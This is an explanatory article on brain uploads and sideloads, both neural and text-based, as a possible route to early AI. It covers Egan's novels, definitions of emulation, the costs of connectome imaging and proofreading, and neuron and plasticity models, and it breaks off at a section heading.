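# Sideloads and Brain Emulation as a Route to Early AI

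## What a sideload is and how it differs from an upload

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to run a particular brain as software. In the standard plan, researchers preserve a brain, image it finely enough to see single neurons and the synapses between them, and trace the images into a wiring map called a connectome. They then build a computer model that follows the map. People informally call the result an upload. Nobody has uploaded a human or any other mammal.

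A sideload is a less demanding alternative to an upload. Its makers adjust a generic model until it responds as a chosen person does, without fully scanning that person's brain. The Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan introduced the word in his novel *Zendegi* (2010), in which the model is adjusted using scans of the person's brain activity. Later writers applied it to language models supplied with a person's diaries, chat logs and answers to questions. A neural sideload is fitted to brain recordings, and a text sideload is fitted to writing or behaviour.

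AI forecasters are interested in all of these because a good enough copy of a competent person could do that person's work, even if nobody yet knew how to build such a mind from scratch.

### Side-loading in *Zendegi*

In Egan's *Zendegi*, Nate Caplan, a rich man who wants to be first in line for uploading, describes side-loading as training a neural network to mimic one particular brain, using many non-intrusive scans of that brain in action. Glenn Russell quotes the passage in his Goodreads review of the book. Caplan places side-loading "midway between the extremes" of uploading, which tries to reproduce everything from microscopic anatomy, and ordinary neural-network training, which uses only stimulus and response and treats the brain as a black box. With side-loading "you get to peer inside the box", but not take it apart.

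The method develops in stages over the novel. Nasim Golestani, an Iranian computer scientist in exile at MIT, uses thousands of scans of finch brains to write software that sings like a zebra finch. She is working within a fictional Human Connectome Project, and when it later loses its funding, she returns to Iran. Fifteen years later she runs the company behind an online virtual-reality game in Tehran. By then the revived project has published a draft map of the human brain, assembled from thousands of scans of dead organ donors. Its scientists made the map to help neurologists diagnose disease, but Nasim wants to turn it into a working simulation. She builds a generic brain model from the public scans and adjusts it with MRI scans of living people, hoping to create "proxies" (computer-controlled characters) that can handle players' unscripted actions.

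Her first success is a proxy of Ashkan Azimi, captain of the national football team. He replays matches in his head while lying in an MRI machine, and the resulting proxy moves as he does on the virtual pitch. Fans love it, but it has none of his personality. A 2010 review in the magazine Strange Horizons attributes this to legal agreements that forbid it and to brain mapping that, in the novel, is not yet advanced enough to copy a whole mind.

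Martin Seymour asks for much more: a proxy of himself that can help raise his young son. He is an Australian journalist living in Tehran, recently widowed and dying of cancer. Nasim scans him while showing him images and prompting him with memories. Martin tests the proxy by entering the game in his son's avatar, so that it takes him for the boy, and misbehaving on purpose. Wyrd Smythe's blog review *Egan: Zendegi* (2022) recounts that the proxy overreacts and Martin is appalled. After his death Nasim turns against the whole attempt, and the book ends with the line "If you want to make it human, make it whole."

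Smythe takes that line to mean that partial function is not enough. That may be true for a person, but the proxy of Azimi, the footballer, is just as partial and works, because a football match involves limited, familiar demands that the scanning sessions covered. Martin's proxy has to be a father, which means responding well to things that nobody rehearsed in the scanner. The contrast matters for forecasting because a good deal of paid work is more like Azimi's case than Martin's. A novel cannot show that either proxy is feasible, and Egan has never offered the book as a forecast. In one of the interviews collected on his website (1997–2009), he complained to the critic Russell Blackford that many enthusiasts mistake an idea that breaks no law of physics for one that will soon be realized.

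The division of labour between donors and scanner in *Zendegi* follows from a difficulty that Egan had already described in 1998. He told another interviewer, Marisa O'Keeffe, that copying a person would require at least identifying trillions of connections between billions of neurons and measuring the strength of each, and that MRI was "still much too crude" for this. He thought the necessary scanning might come fifty years after computers fast enough to run the copy. In the novel, dead donors supply the wiring, and MRI scans of the living person are used only to tune it.

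### The jewel

Egan had already written about a machine that learns to be someone in his short story *Learning to Be Me*, published in 1990 and included in a 1995 collection. Everyone in the story carries a small computer in the skull from childhood, officially called the Ndoli Device but usually known as "the jewel". The jewel receives the same sensory signals and chemical messages from the blood as the brain does. A separate component, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and, wherever they differ, alters the jewel slightly until they agree. At around thirty, most people have surgeons connect the jewel to the body in place of the brain. Technicians compare the outgoing signals from the jewel and the brain for a week, and after finding no difference they discard the brain.

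Engineers would now call the teacher's procedure a form of distillation, training a model to reproduce the behaviour of one that takes more computation to run, in this case a brain. Two details in the story anticipate the technical problems of sideloading. First, the teacher samples only certain critical neurons, because monitoring all of them would produce too much data and damage too much tissue, and a theorem in the story bounds the resulting error. Second, the narrator learns in an engineering course that feedback can make a flexible enough network mimic almost any system, but that this "sheds no light whatsoever on the nature of the system being emulated".

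One Sunday the narrator's body stops obeying him. He works out that he is the jewel, that he never controlled anything, and that his intentions had matched the body's actions only because the teacher kept correcting him. Engineers will recognize the problem, since a model that is corrected at every step may match its target perfectly and still drift once the corrections stop.

The jewel learns from decades of recordings made inside the skull, while Nasim has only data from some MRI sessions. She uses a generic model to make up for the missing data.

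### How the word changed its meaning

The word reached LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, in the early 2010s. Members were discussing the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that brain imaging might capture enough about a person for a future superintelligence to rebuild their mind. Christiano estimated that about a billion bits of genetic information specify a newborn's brain, and that people form long-term memories at one or two bits per second, which adds about another billion by adulthood. Ten billion bits might then be enough, and existing scanners could just about collect that many. One reader said they had never noticed that a person could already gather side-loading data.

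The estimate is of how much information it would take to pick out one brain, given a working simulation of how brains develop. It leaves open whether the ten billion bits from a scanner would be the right ones. Another participant raised a related worry about an experiment that had used brain scans to reconstruct the videos people were watching. The software built each reconstruction as a weighted sum of a few hundred YouTube clips, so lettering from a music video could appear in a scene that had none. A sideload has the same weakness, because the generic model fills gaps in the recordings with other people's material, and the output doesn't show which parts were filled in.

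Sideloading stopped involving brain scans once language models could read book-length prompts. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, define it as building a digital model of a living person and improving it in rounds with that person's feedback. In practice, they give a language model a long file of facts about the person, a file of memories, samples of the person's style and a set of rules for playing the role. They also posted a shorter version, *Sideloading: creating a model of a person via LLM with very large prompt*, on LessWrong. Both versions credit Egan but describe his novel incorrectly. In their account, the hero adjusts his model until nobody can tell it from the original, whereas in the book he tests it and rejects it.

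Turchin and Sitelew distinguish their method from uploading, which needs physical access to the brain and leaves the subject passive, and from reconstruction, in which a future superintelligence infers a mind from the traces it left. Their subject takes an active part, choosing the facts that best predict his own behaviour and judging the answers. The distinction is sensible, but text sideloads fit oddly on Caplan's scale. A language model that learns a person from writing has access only to visible behaviour and treats the brain as a black box, which is the extreme that Caplan contrasted with side-loading. The method does keep the novel's two-step recipe, with a language model trained on the writing of millions of people in place of the donors' brains and a diary in place of the MRI scan.

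### Emulation and simulation

Whether a sideload of either kind copies a mind or only its outward behavior depends on whether it is an emulation or a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction from the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches the original system's outputs but may use any internal means to do so. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

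Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, and it may do very well on subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the writer never recorded, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation would contain any trace of the memory stored in the brain, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the language model's failure to an information bottleneck, since a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

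Rough arithmetic supports them. Turchin's own files came to about 1.1 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or four to five million characters. English prose is commonly estimated to carry around one bit of information per character, so the files hold a few hundred times less than the billion bits that Christiano allowed for a lifetime of memories. Turchin and Sitelew could reply that some bits matter more than others. A person's age, nationality and mother tongue predict a great deal, while the name of an old schoolteacher predicts almost nothing, so a short list of well-chosen facts could account for much of someone's ordinary conduct. This reply defends the text sideload as a simulation, but memories that were never recorded would still be missing.

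To decide which models deserve the name of emulation at all, Zanichelli and colleagues introduce the term "minimal brain emulation" and set minimum requirements along seven scales:

- **Connectivity** runs from random or invented wiring, through statistical rules, to a complete connectome with verified synapses.
- **Coverage** runs from a small circuit to the whole brain and beyond it to the body. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.
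- **Cell types** run from a single kind of neuron to a diverse set that may include cells other than neurons.
- **Plasticity** runs from a frozen network to one in which connections grow and disappear.
- **Neuron detail** runs from the simple units of ordinary artificial networks to neurons with several separately modelled compartments.
- **Neuromodulation**, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave, runs from none to several interacting systems.
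- **Time resolution** runs from no concept of time to microseconds.

An emulation would need plasticity rules to hold down a job. These rules govern how synapses and neurons change with use, which is how a brain learns. A model with perfect wiring but no plasticity rules might recall the past and hold a conversation, but it could not learn a skill or remember the conversation a week later.

A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate emulation. It could have all the required parts and still get the behaviour wrong, so how faithfully it predicts the original brain has to be measured separately. The forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines emulation by behaviour rather than mechanism, requiring a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. Two people who give different dates for the first emulation may be using different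 tests.

A neural sideload falls between the categories. Its makers fit it to internal activity as well as to outputs, so it arguably matches the brain's processes. But what counts as emulation depends on the chosen level of detail. MRI shows activity across the whole brain but blurs together enormous numbers of neurons, so a model could match the scans in every region and still work quite differently at the level of cells. Nobody knows how much of that fine detail a person's character and skills depend on. Zanichelli and colleagues count the question of which biological details are necessary among the field's central unsolved problems.

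| | Upload | Neural sideload | Text sideload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the person | Images of the whole brain, fine enough to show synapses | Recordings of the living brain at work | Writing, answers, observed behaviour |
| What fills the gaps | General knowledge of how neurons and synapses behave | A generic model built from other people's brains | A language model trained on other people's text |
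| What the makers try to copy | The wiring and the processes that run on it | Patterns of brain activity and the responses they produce | The responses |
| Chief weakness | Wiring alone does not reveal how each neuron behaves | The recordings do not show the person's own wiring | Anything the person never put on record |

### Why the order of arrival matters

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An upload of one accountant would not meet this definition, though uploads of people from every profession might. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Emulated people could qualify if there were enough of them, because this definition depends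 on effects rather than design.

Amplification means getting more capability from a human-level mind by running it faster, copying it, organising the copies or modifying it. The LessWrong reference entry *Whole brain emulation* mentions speed, copying and the option of keeping backups while an emulation experiments on itself, advantages that no biological worker has.

If sideloads or uploads came before AGI, amplified copies of good researchers could work on AI, and a forecast that assumed an ordinary human workforce would put AGI too late. If AGI came first, AI systems could take over the scanning and modelling, and emulation would be a result of AI and no longer matter as a route to early AI.

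The two lines of research can also affect each other well before either is finished. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which give AI developers dangerous capabilities. *WBE and DRL* describes how something similar could happen with brain recordings. Developers would record many people's brain activity or eye movements and train an ordinary neural network to match them. The aim would be brain-like AI, which uses the brain's principles of learning without modeling any individual. The essay finds it quite plausible that this approach would reach AGI long before emulation does, because it avoids scanning a whole brain and the expense of running one. Egan had already treated the same idea as comedy. In a scene quoted in a forum thread on the novel's satire of rationalists, a superintelligence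 project announces that the brain-map data has given it vital clues and promises a godlike machine within five years.

The experiments listed in *WBE and DRL*, from 2014 to 2019, are far more modest. For instance, researchers used eye-tracking to help software shorten sentences and EEG recordings to help it analyse music. The essay says that such methods did not necessarily beat the standard ones on any task, and that simply training on more data would probably have worked better in most cases.

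## Scanning a brain: preservation, imaging and tracing

To upload a person, researchers would first need the connectome of that person's brain, and every known way of producing one starts from a dead brain. Scanning is difficult because the parts are so small. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 20 nanometres, a scan of a human brain would contain about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels. A map of the Earth's surface with pixels two millimetres wide would have about as many pixels.

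### Fixing the tissue

The first step is fixation. As the animal dies, technicians pump chemicals such as formaldehyde through its blood vessels to lock the tissue's structure in place, and then remove the brain. Imaging can then take years without harming the result. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard mapping a whole mammalian brain as hard but not fundamentally limited, whereas they expect recording from every neuron in a living one to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

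No known instrument can scan a whole living brain at this resolution. Electron microscopes need thin, stained sections or a freshly cut surface. Light scatters in tissue, so optical microscopes can resolve single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a human brain, which is about 93 millimetres high. X-rays go deeper, but the dose needed for fine detail damages the sample. MRI is harmless but far too coarse. A one-millimetre voxel covers about 70,000 neurons on average, and its signal shrinks with its volume, so going to ten nanometres would cut the signal by a factor of 10¹⁵. Averaging repeated scans improves the signal-to-noise ratio only with the square root of their number, so making up the loss would take about 10³⁰ scans. Nobody has ruled out another method, but the known ones fall short by many orders of magnitude.

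### Slicing or swelling, then imaging

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy. Technicians stain the fixed tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible, and typically cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some microscopes send electrons through each section. Others scan the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and repeat until no tissue is left. A human brain would yield about three million sections at 30 nanometres each. Technicians would have to divide it into blocks first, and people or software would have to match up every axon that crosses a cut.

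The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan in parallel. They record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can image it. Light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres. Technicians embed a slice of brain in a gel, loosen the tissue chemically and add water. The gel then swells evenly in all directions. If it grows sixteenfold in each dimension, details that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart. The volume grows about 4,000 times, so a human brain treated this way would fill about five cubic metres.

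Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recent version called LICONN. Its developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours on a standard laboratory microscope, and they could trace neurons in the images about as accurately as in electron microscope images. The table compares the two methods using figures from the same report.

| | Electron microscopy, 91 beams | Expansion microscopy, LICONN |
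|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Under 10 nanometres across; in depth, the thickness of a section | About 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth |
| Average speed | 100–200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second |
| Reveals | Membranes, synapses and structures inside cells | Cell shapes and synapses, plus any protein that technicians label |
| Misses | Most proteins, and usually the direct electrical contacts between cells | The finest structures, and any protein that nobody labelled |
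| Typical damage | Lost or torn sections | Uneven swelling |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per microscope, with similar maintenance costs over 3–5 years | A relatively cheap standard microscope |

LICONN is slow mainly because of the microscope its developers used. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels per second and has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour. Its resolution is 250 by 250 by 750 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. Those figures include fourfold expansion, so the optics alone resolve about 1,000 nanometres. Reaching LICONN's 20 nanometres would take fiftyfold expansion or much sharper lenses. ExA-SPIM's developers are working on a better lens, which should bring the resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres.

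X-ray microscopes at synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense beams, can trade resolution for speed. An Asian-Pacific consortium called SYNAPSE images a cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, a human brain would take a little over two years. Its target resolution of 300 nanometres is enough to map cells and long fibres but not synapses. Other researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, though only in small samples.

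### Labelling molecules

A wiring diagram does not show how strongly a synapse acts or how a neuron responds to its inputs. Both depend on proteins, so the choice of imaging method partly depends on which proteins an emulation would need. In the forum dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a researcher known as davidad tries to narrow the list. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the narrow gap at a synapse, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so the important proteins should be in the membranes and synapses, especially those that pass through the membrane and control current.

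Davidad expects dozens of relevantly different kinds and gives about a 70% chance that measuring them will block uploading. The argument applies better to fast thinking than to learning, because learning takes minutes to days, which leaves time for slower chemistry to affect it.

Expansion microscopy has the advantage here, because technicians can attach fluorescent antibodies to particular proteins, wash them out and repeat with others. Researchers have imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain this way. Synchrotron X-rays allow very few distinct labels, which davidad calls the main tradeoff for their speed. Electron microscopy can reveal more chemistry than the table suggests, because software can sometimes infer molecules from shapes. FlyWire, an online project that maps the fruit fly's brain, used such software to assign most of the neurons a main neurotransmitter, the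 chemical a neuron releases at its synapses. Nobody knows how many other properties software could infer. If technicians leave out a protein that turns out to matter, they cannot go back and stain for it in tissue that the scan has used up.

### Tracing the neurons and correcting the errors

Software first aligns neighbouring images so that each structure continues from one to the next. It then divides the volume into cells. One widely used type of neural network for this step, the flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a neuron and repeatedly predicts which surrounding voxels belong to the same cell. Other networks mark the synapses and identify the neuron on each side.

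Even a low error rate per image makes a mistake likely over the length of an axon. One millimetre of axon spans 50,000 images at 20 nanometres each. Software that followed the axon correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of tracing the whole millimetre without a mistake. The software makes two kinds of mistake: splitting one neuron into pieces and merging two neurons into one. A merge can be especially damaging because it gives one cell another's connections.

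People then correct the mistakes, a step called proofreading. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron on a sample of human cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 40 hours for just the local part of the axon of one mouse pyramidal neuron, a common type of cortical cell with a long, finely branched axon. At the $10 an hour they assume for outsourced proofreaders, that work would cost about $400.

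Even a finished connectome contains errors. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating proofreading, calls checking an entire segmentation intractable. Proofreaders aim for a target completeness, often measured as the share of synapses that belong to recognisable neurons rather than loose fragments.

Automated proofreading is advancing quickly. Google's PATHFINDER system proposes many ways to join fragments, and a second model with a wider view scores how plausible each resulting shape is for a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER increased proofreaders' output 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse cortex, though they say the gain still has to be confirmed on other datasets. Google Research then added artificial neuron shapes, generated by MoGen, to the training data and cut reconstruction errors by another 4.4%. It estimates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading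 on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, these figures imply that proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years, or about six minutes per neuron.

Protein barcoding could make long stretches of tracing unnecessary. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, so two distant fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell. The non-profit E11 Bio has developed this into a platform called PRISM. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. With 18 markers, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

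A human brain would need more markers. Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. If every barcode were equally likely and a neuron connected to 5,000 others, the chance that one of those partners shared its barcode would be about 0.015%, and about 12 million neurons in a human brain would be ambiguous. With 18 markers, the chance would be nearly 2%. The neurons' positions would resolve many of these cases.

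Delivery is probably the harder problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leading virus injected into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells. The neurons also have to make the proteins themselves, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain while still alive.

### Which brains researchers have mapped

The first complete connectome was of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* recounts how researchers coloured in its cells by hand from one section to the next and published the map in 1986, after 16 years of work. About ten worm connectomes now exist.

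In October 2024, FlyWire published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The map is based on 21 million electron microscope images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The male's map has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research says that checking and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

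Several groups have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish, and software has traced the neurons. Proofreading was still under way when Zanichelli and colleagues published their report in September 2025. Google Research names entire fish brains as the field's next goal.

No complete mouse connectome exists. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, from the MICrONS project. Princeton University (2025) reports that the team first recorded brain activity in the living mouse while it watched video clips, then mapped more than half a billion connections in the same tissue. The piece contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 proofreaders had cleaned up the axon tracings of just over 1,700 of them.

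The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a $150 million programme in 2023 to develop methods for the rest. NINDS, one of its institutes, lists eleven grants, several for electron microscopy of the mouse brain. The next targets are pieces of about 10 cubic millimetres. NIH funding changes in early 2025 appear to have affected a Harvard-led project to map such a piece, although the technical work seems to have continued.

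Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the fly images, told The Transmitter that he now wants to run smaller comparative scans for researchers who lack the equipment, rather than pursue another giant connectome. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports that researchers estimate a mouse connectome will take another 10 to 15 years.

The record for human tissue is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed the sample from the temporal cortex during an epilepsy operation. Software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it, but only 104 cells in the original release had been proofread.

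### What a connectome costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost per reconstructed neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the same project, extends the trend to about $1 by 2030. It sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse (about $14 per neuron) and $100 billion for a human (about $1.20 per neuron).

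The price per neuron has fallen, but the trend compares different species, whose neurons differ in size. According to the summary's figures, a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and 10,000 times the volume, so there is about 20 times as much tissue to image per neuron. For a human brain, it is about 30 times as much. A price achieved on fish larvae may therefore not carry over to mammals.

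E11 Bio (2024) gives a step-by-step estimate for the mouse, adapted from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging with electron microscopes would cost $300 million over five years. Alignment and tracing would add $800 million over two years, and proofreading would add between $7 billion and $21 billion. E11 Bio has an interest in showing that proofreading is the bottleneck, since it sells an alternative, but the labour figures above also suggest that it is. At $400 per neuron, proofreading all 70 million neurons would cost $28 billion.

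PATHFINDER changes this estimate more than any other recent advance. If its 84-fold gain held across the brain, the cost of proofreading would fall to about $80 million to $250 million, and the total cost to less than $1.4 billion. Estimates from before PATHFINDER, such as the Wellcome Trust's 15 years and $10 billion quoted in Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, therefore probably overstate the cost.

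### The numbers for a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is some 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* uses a rounder ratio of 1,000. Imaging time depends on volume, while proofreading depends more on the number of neurons.

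At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. A 91-beam electron microscope averaging 200 million voxels per second would need about 190,000 years to image it, so finishing in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes. This estimate is optimistic. The same rate implies about 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues, scaling up an existing project, estimate 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. On that basis, a human brain would take around half a million microscope-years.

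LICONN at its demonstrated speed would need about 900,000 microscope-years. Its voxels are more than twice as big as the electron microscope's, so comparing microscope-years understates the gap in speed. For voxels of equal size, the electron microscope is about twelve times as fast.

At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up about 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). That is around 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without spoiling later tracing. The same compression would reduce the total to 19 exabytes, or 19 million terabytes, which the largest data-centre operators could probably store.

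Proofreading a whole human brain at 3.5 hours per neuron would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million person-years. That is roughly a year's work for everyone employed in the United States. The true average could be higher, because the human sample was a slab only 170 micrometres thick and nobody had to follow long axons past its edges. It could also be lower, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with simpler shapes.

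The table shows what each improvement would do to these figures if nothing else changed.

| Figure for one human brain | Present value | Improvement | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope time | 190,000 years | Voxels of 20 nanometres instead of 10 | 24,000 years |
| Electron microscope time | 190,000 years | Constant running at burst speed | 11,000 years |
| Expansion microscope time | 900,000 years | ExA-SPIM's speed at LICONN's resolution | 16,000 years |
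| Stored images | 2.4 zettabytes | 128-fold compression | 19 exabytes |
| Proofreading | 300 billion hours | PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain | 3.6 billion hours |

Larger voxels would also cut the uncompressed data eightfold, to about 0.3 zettabytes, but they are at the coarse end of what researchers accept and could make thin axons harder to trace. Extra rounds of protein labelling would increase the amount of data, since each round requires imaging the tissue again.

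At $10 an hour, PATHFINDER's gain would reduce the proofreading bill from $3 trillion to $36 billion. Imaging would then cost far more than proofreading, since E11 Bio's figure of $300 million for the mouse scales to about $720 billion for a human, or more than $8 per neuron. At current prices, imaging with electron microscopes would therefore exceed the $100 billion threshold even if proofreading were free. Alignment and tracing would scale to another $1.9 trillion, although that figure is less certain because it depends on computing prices and software efficiency.

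Expansion microscopy could reduce the cost of imaging the most. ExA-SPIM microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so the 16,000 needed to scan a human brain in a year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, excluding staff and chemicals. Nobody has yet built a microscope that scans that fast at the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

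## Making a scanned brain run: neuron models, learning rules and results in animals

To make a connectome run, modellers have to add an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs, a sign and a strength for every connection, and sensory input, usually from a simulated body. An emulation that learns also needs plasticity rules. A scan reveals little of this directly, so modellers borrow the missing numbers from other experiments, guess them from the shapes in the images, or adjust them until the model behaves properly.

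### From wiring to activity

Most neurons in flies and mammals communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the axon. The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied it to the FlyWire map of the fruit fly's brain. They gave all 127,400 neurons in their version of the map the same two equations:

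dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts. The total drive from the neuron's synapses is g, also in millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the drive fades. When v reaches a threshold of −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. Its voltage then returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. In every neuron it connects to, g jumps after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds by an amount w:

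w = s × k × W

The connectome supplies k, the number of synapses from the first neuron to the second. The sign s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. W is 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the brain. By the model's equations, a spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage of a neuron at rest by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 excitatory synapses must act together to make the neuron fire.

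Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number themselves, W. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a particular motor neuron reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate. The other constants came from earlier recordings and models.

Shiu and colleagues set the signs using the transmitters predicted in the FlyWire map, treating acetylcholine as excitatory and both GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. About 7% of neurons appear to use dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. The model counts these neurons as excitatory too, although their transmitters often change how a circuit responds instead of simply exciting it. The riskiest guess is that glutamate, the predicted transmitter of about 24% of the neurons, is always inhibitory. In flies it can excite or inhibit, and nobody can yet tell which it does at each connection across the whole brain.

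A more detailed alternative goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who modelled the squid's giant axon in 1952. Their equation replaces the fixed threshold with the ion channels that produce a spike:

C dv/dt = I − G₁m³h(v − E₁) − G₂n⁴(v − E₂) − G₃(v − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the input current. The other three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each G is the maximum conductance of one kind of channel, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. They change at rates that depend on v, so the equations produce spikes without a separate firing rule. Modellers can add other channels to reproduce neurons that fire in bursts or fire more slowly under steady input. They can also split a neuron into compartments,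 each with its own voltage, so that an input on a distant branch has a different effect from one near the cell body.

Each refinement adds numbers that a connectome doesn't contain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have directly measured only a small fraction of the worm's ion channels, so modellers infer the rest from related channels in other species. Recordings of ordinary brain activity only partly narrow down these values, because different sets of values can often produce the same activity.

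### Why a frozen brain cannot learn

In the fly model, w never changes. When input stops, g fades within tens of milliseconds and the voltage soon follows, so the model retains a trace of recent events only if loops of neurons keep one another firing. Real brains also appear to use sustained activity to hold things in mind for short periods, so a person emulated with frozen synapses might still be able to hold a conversation. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one reader gives the example of asking someone to picture an upside-down purple tree and answer questions about it. The request is new, but the person can answer at once by combining things they already know.

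The same reader doubts that such an emulation would be worth much, because people solve hard problems by learning over days and weeks. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a great deal of string theory but could not build new work on it. Another participant proposed a harder case, a mathematics olympiad medallist uploaded just before the exam, and guessed that the copy would do about as well as the original. The sceptic replied that the medallist had done most of the important learning in the months of practice beforehand. If so, a frozen upload could take this exam but could not learn what it needed for a different one.

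Davidad expects uploads made by any process he knows of to be unable to learn or form memories. The dialogue compares them to H.M., a patient who could not form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. An upload with no plasticity would be a little more impaired than H.M., who still improved at tasks such as tracing a shape in a mirror. Davidad thinks such uploads might still be useful if people could break difficult thinking into short, separate pieces, but he is very unsure whether they can.

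A plasticity rule is an equation for w. In one common type, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed:

Δw = A e^(−Δt/θ) if the sender fires first

Δw = −B e^(−Δt/θ) if the receiver fires first

Δt is the time between the two spikes, θ sets how close together they must be, and A and B set the size of the change. A scan could at best capture w at the moment of death. It would not directly show A, B or θ, which describe how w responds to experience and may differ between kinds of synapse. Dopamine and other chemicals can also control whether a change happens at all. Brains also grow and remove synapses, which no equation for the strength of an existing synapse can represent.

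Some learning takes place outside synapses. Another commenter on the dialogue cites the textbook *Principles of Neural Design* on how worms change their preferred temperature. The change happens in the signalling chemistry inside a neuron, takes several hours and requires the cell to make new proteins. Davidad's argument from the speed of thought would exclude this kind of chemistry.

Another reason plasticity is probably the largest uncertainty in emulation is that its errors can accumulate. In a frozen model, a small error in W stays fixed, but a slightly wrong learning rule may push the synapses further from where the real brain would have put them with each experience. A copy that was accurate at first could drift badly within a month.

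### The worm

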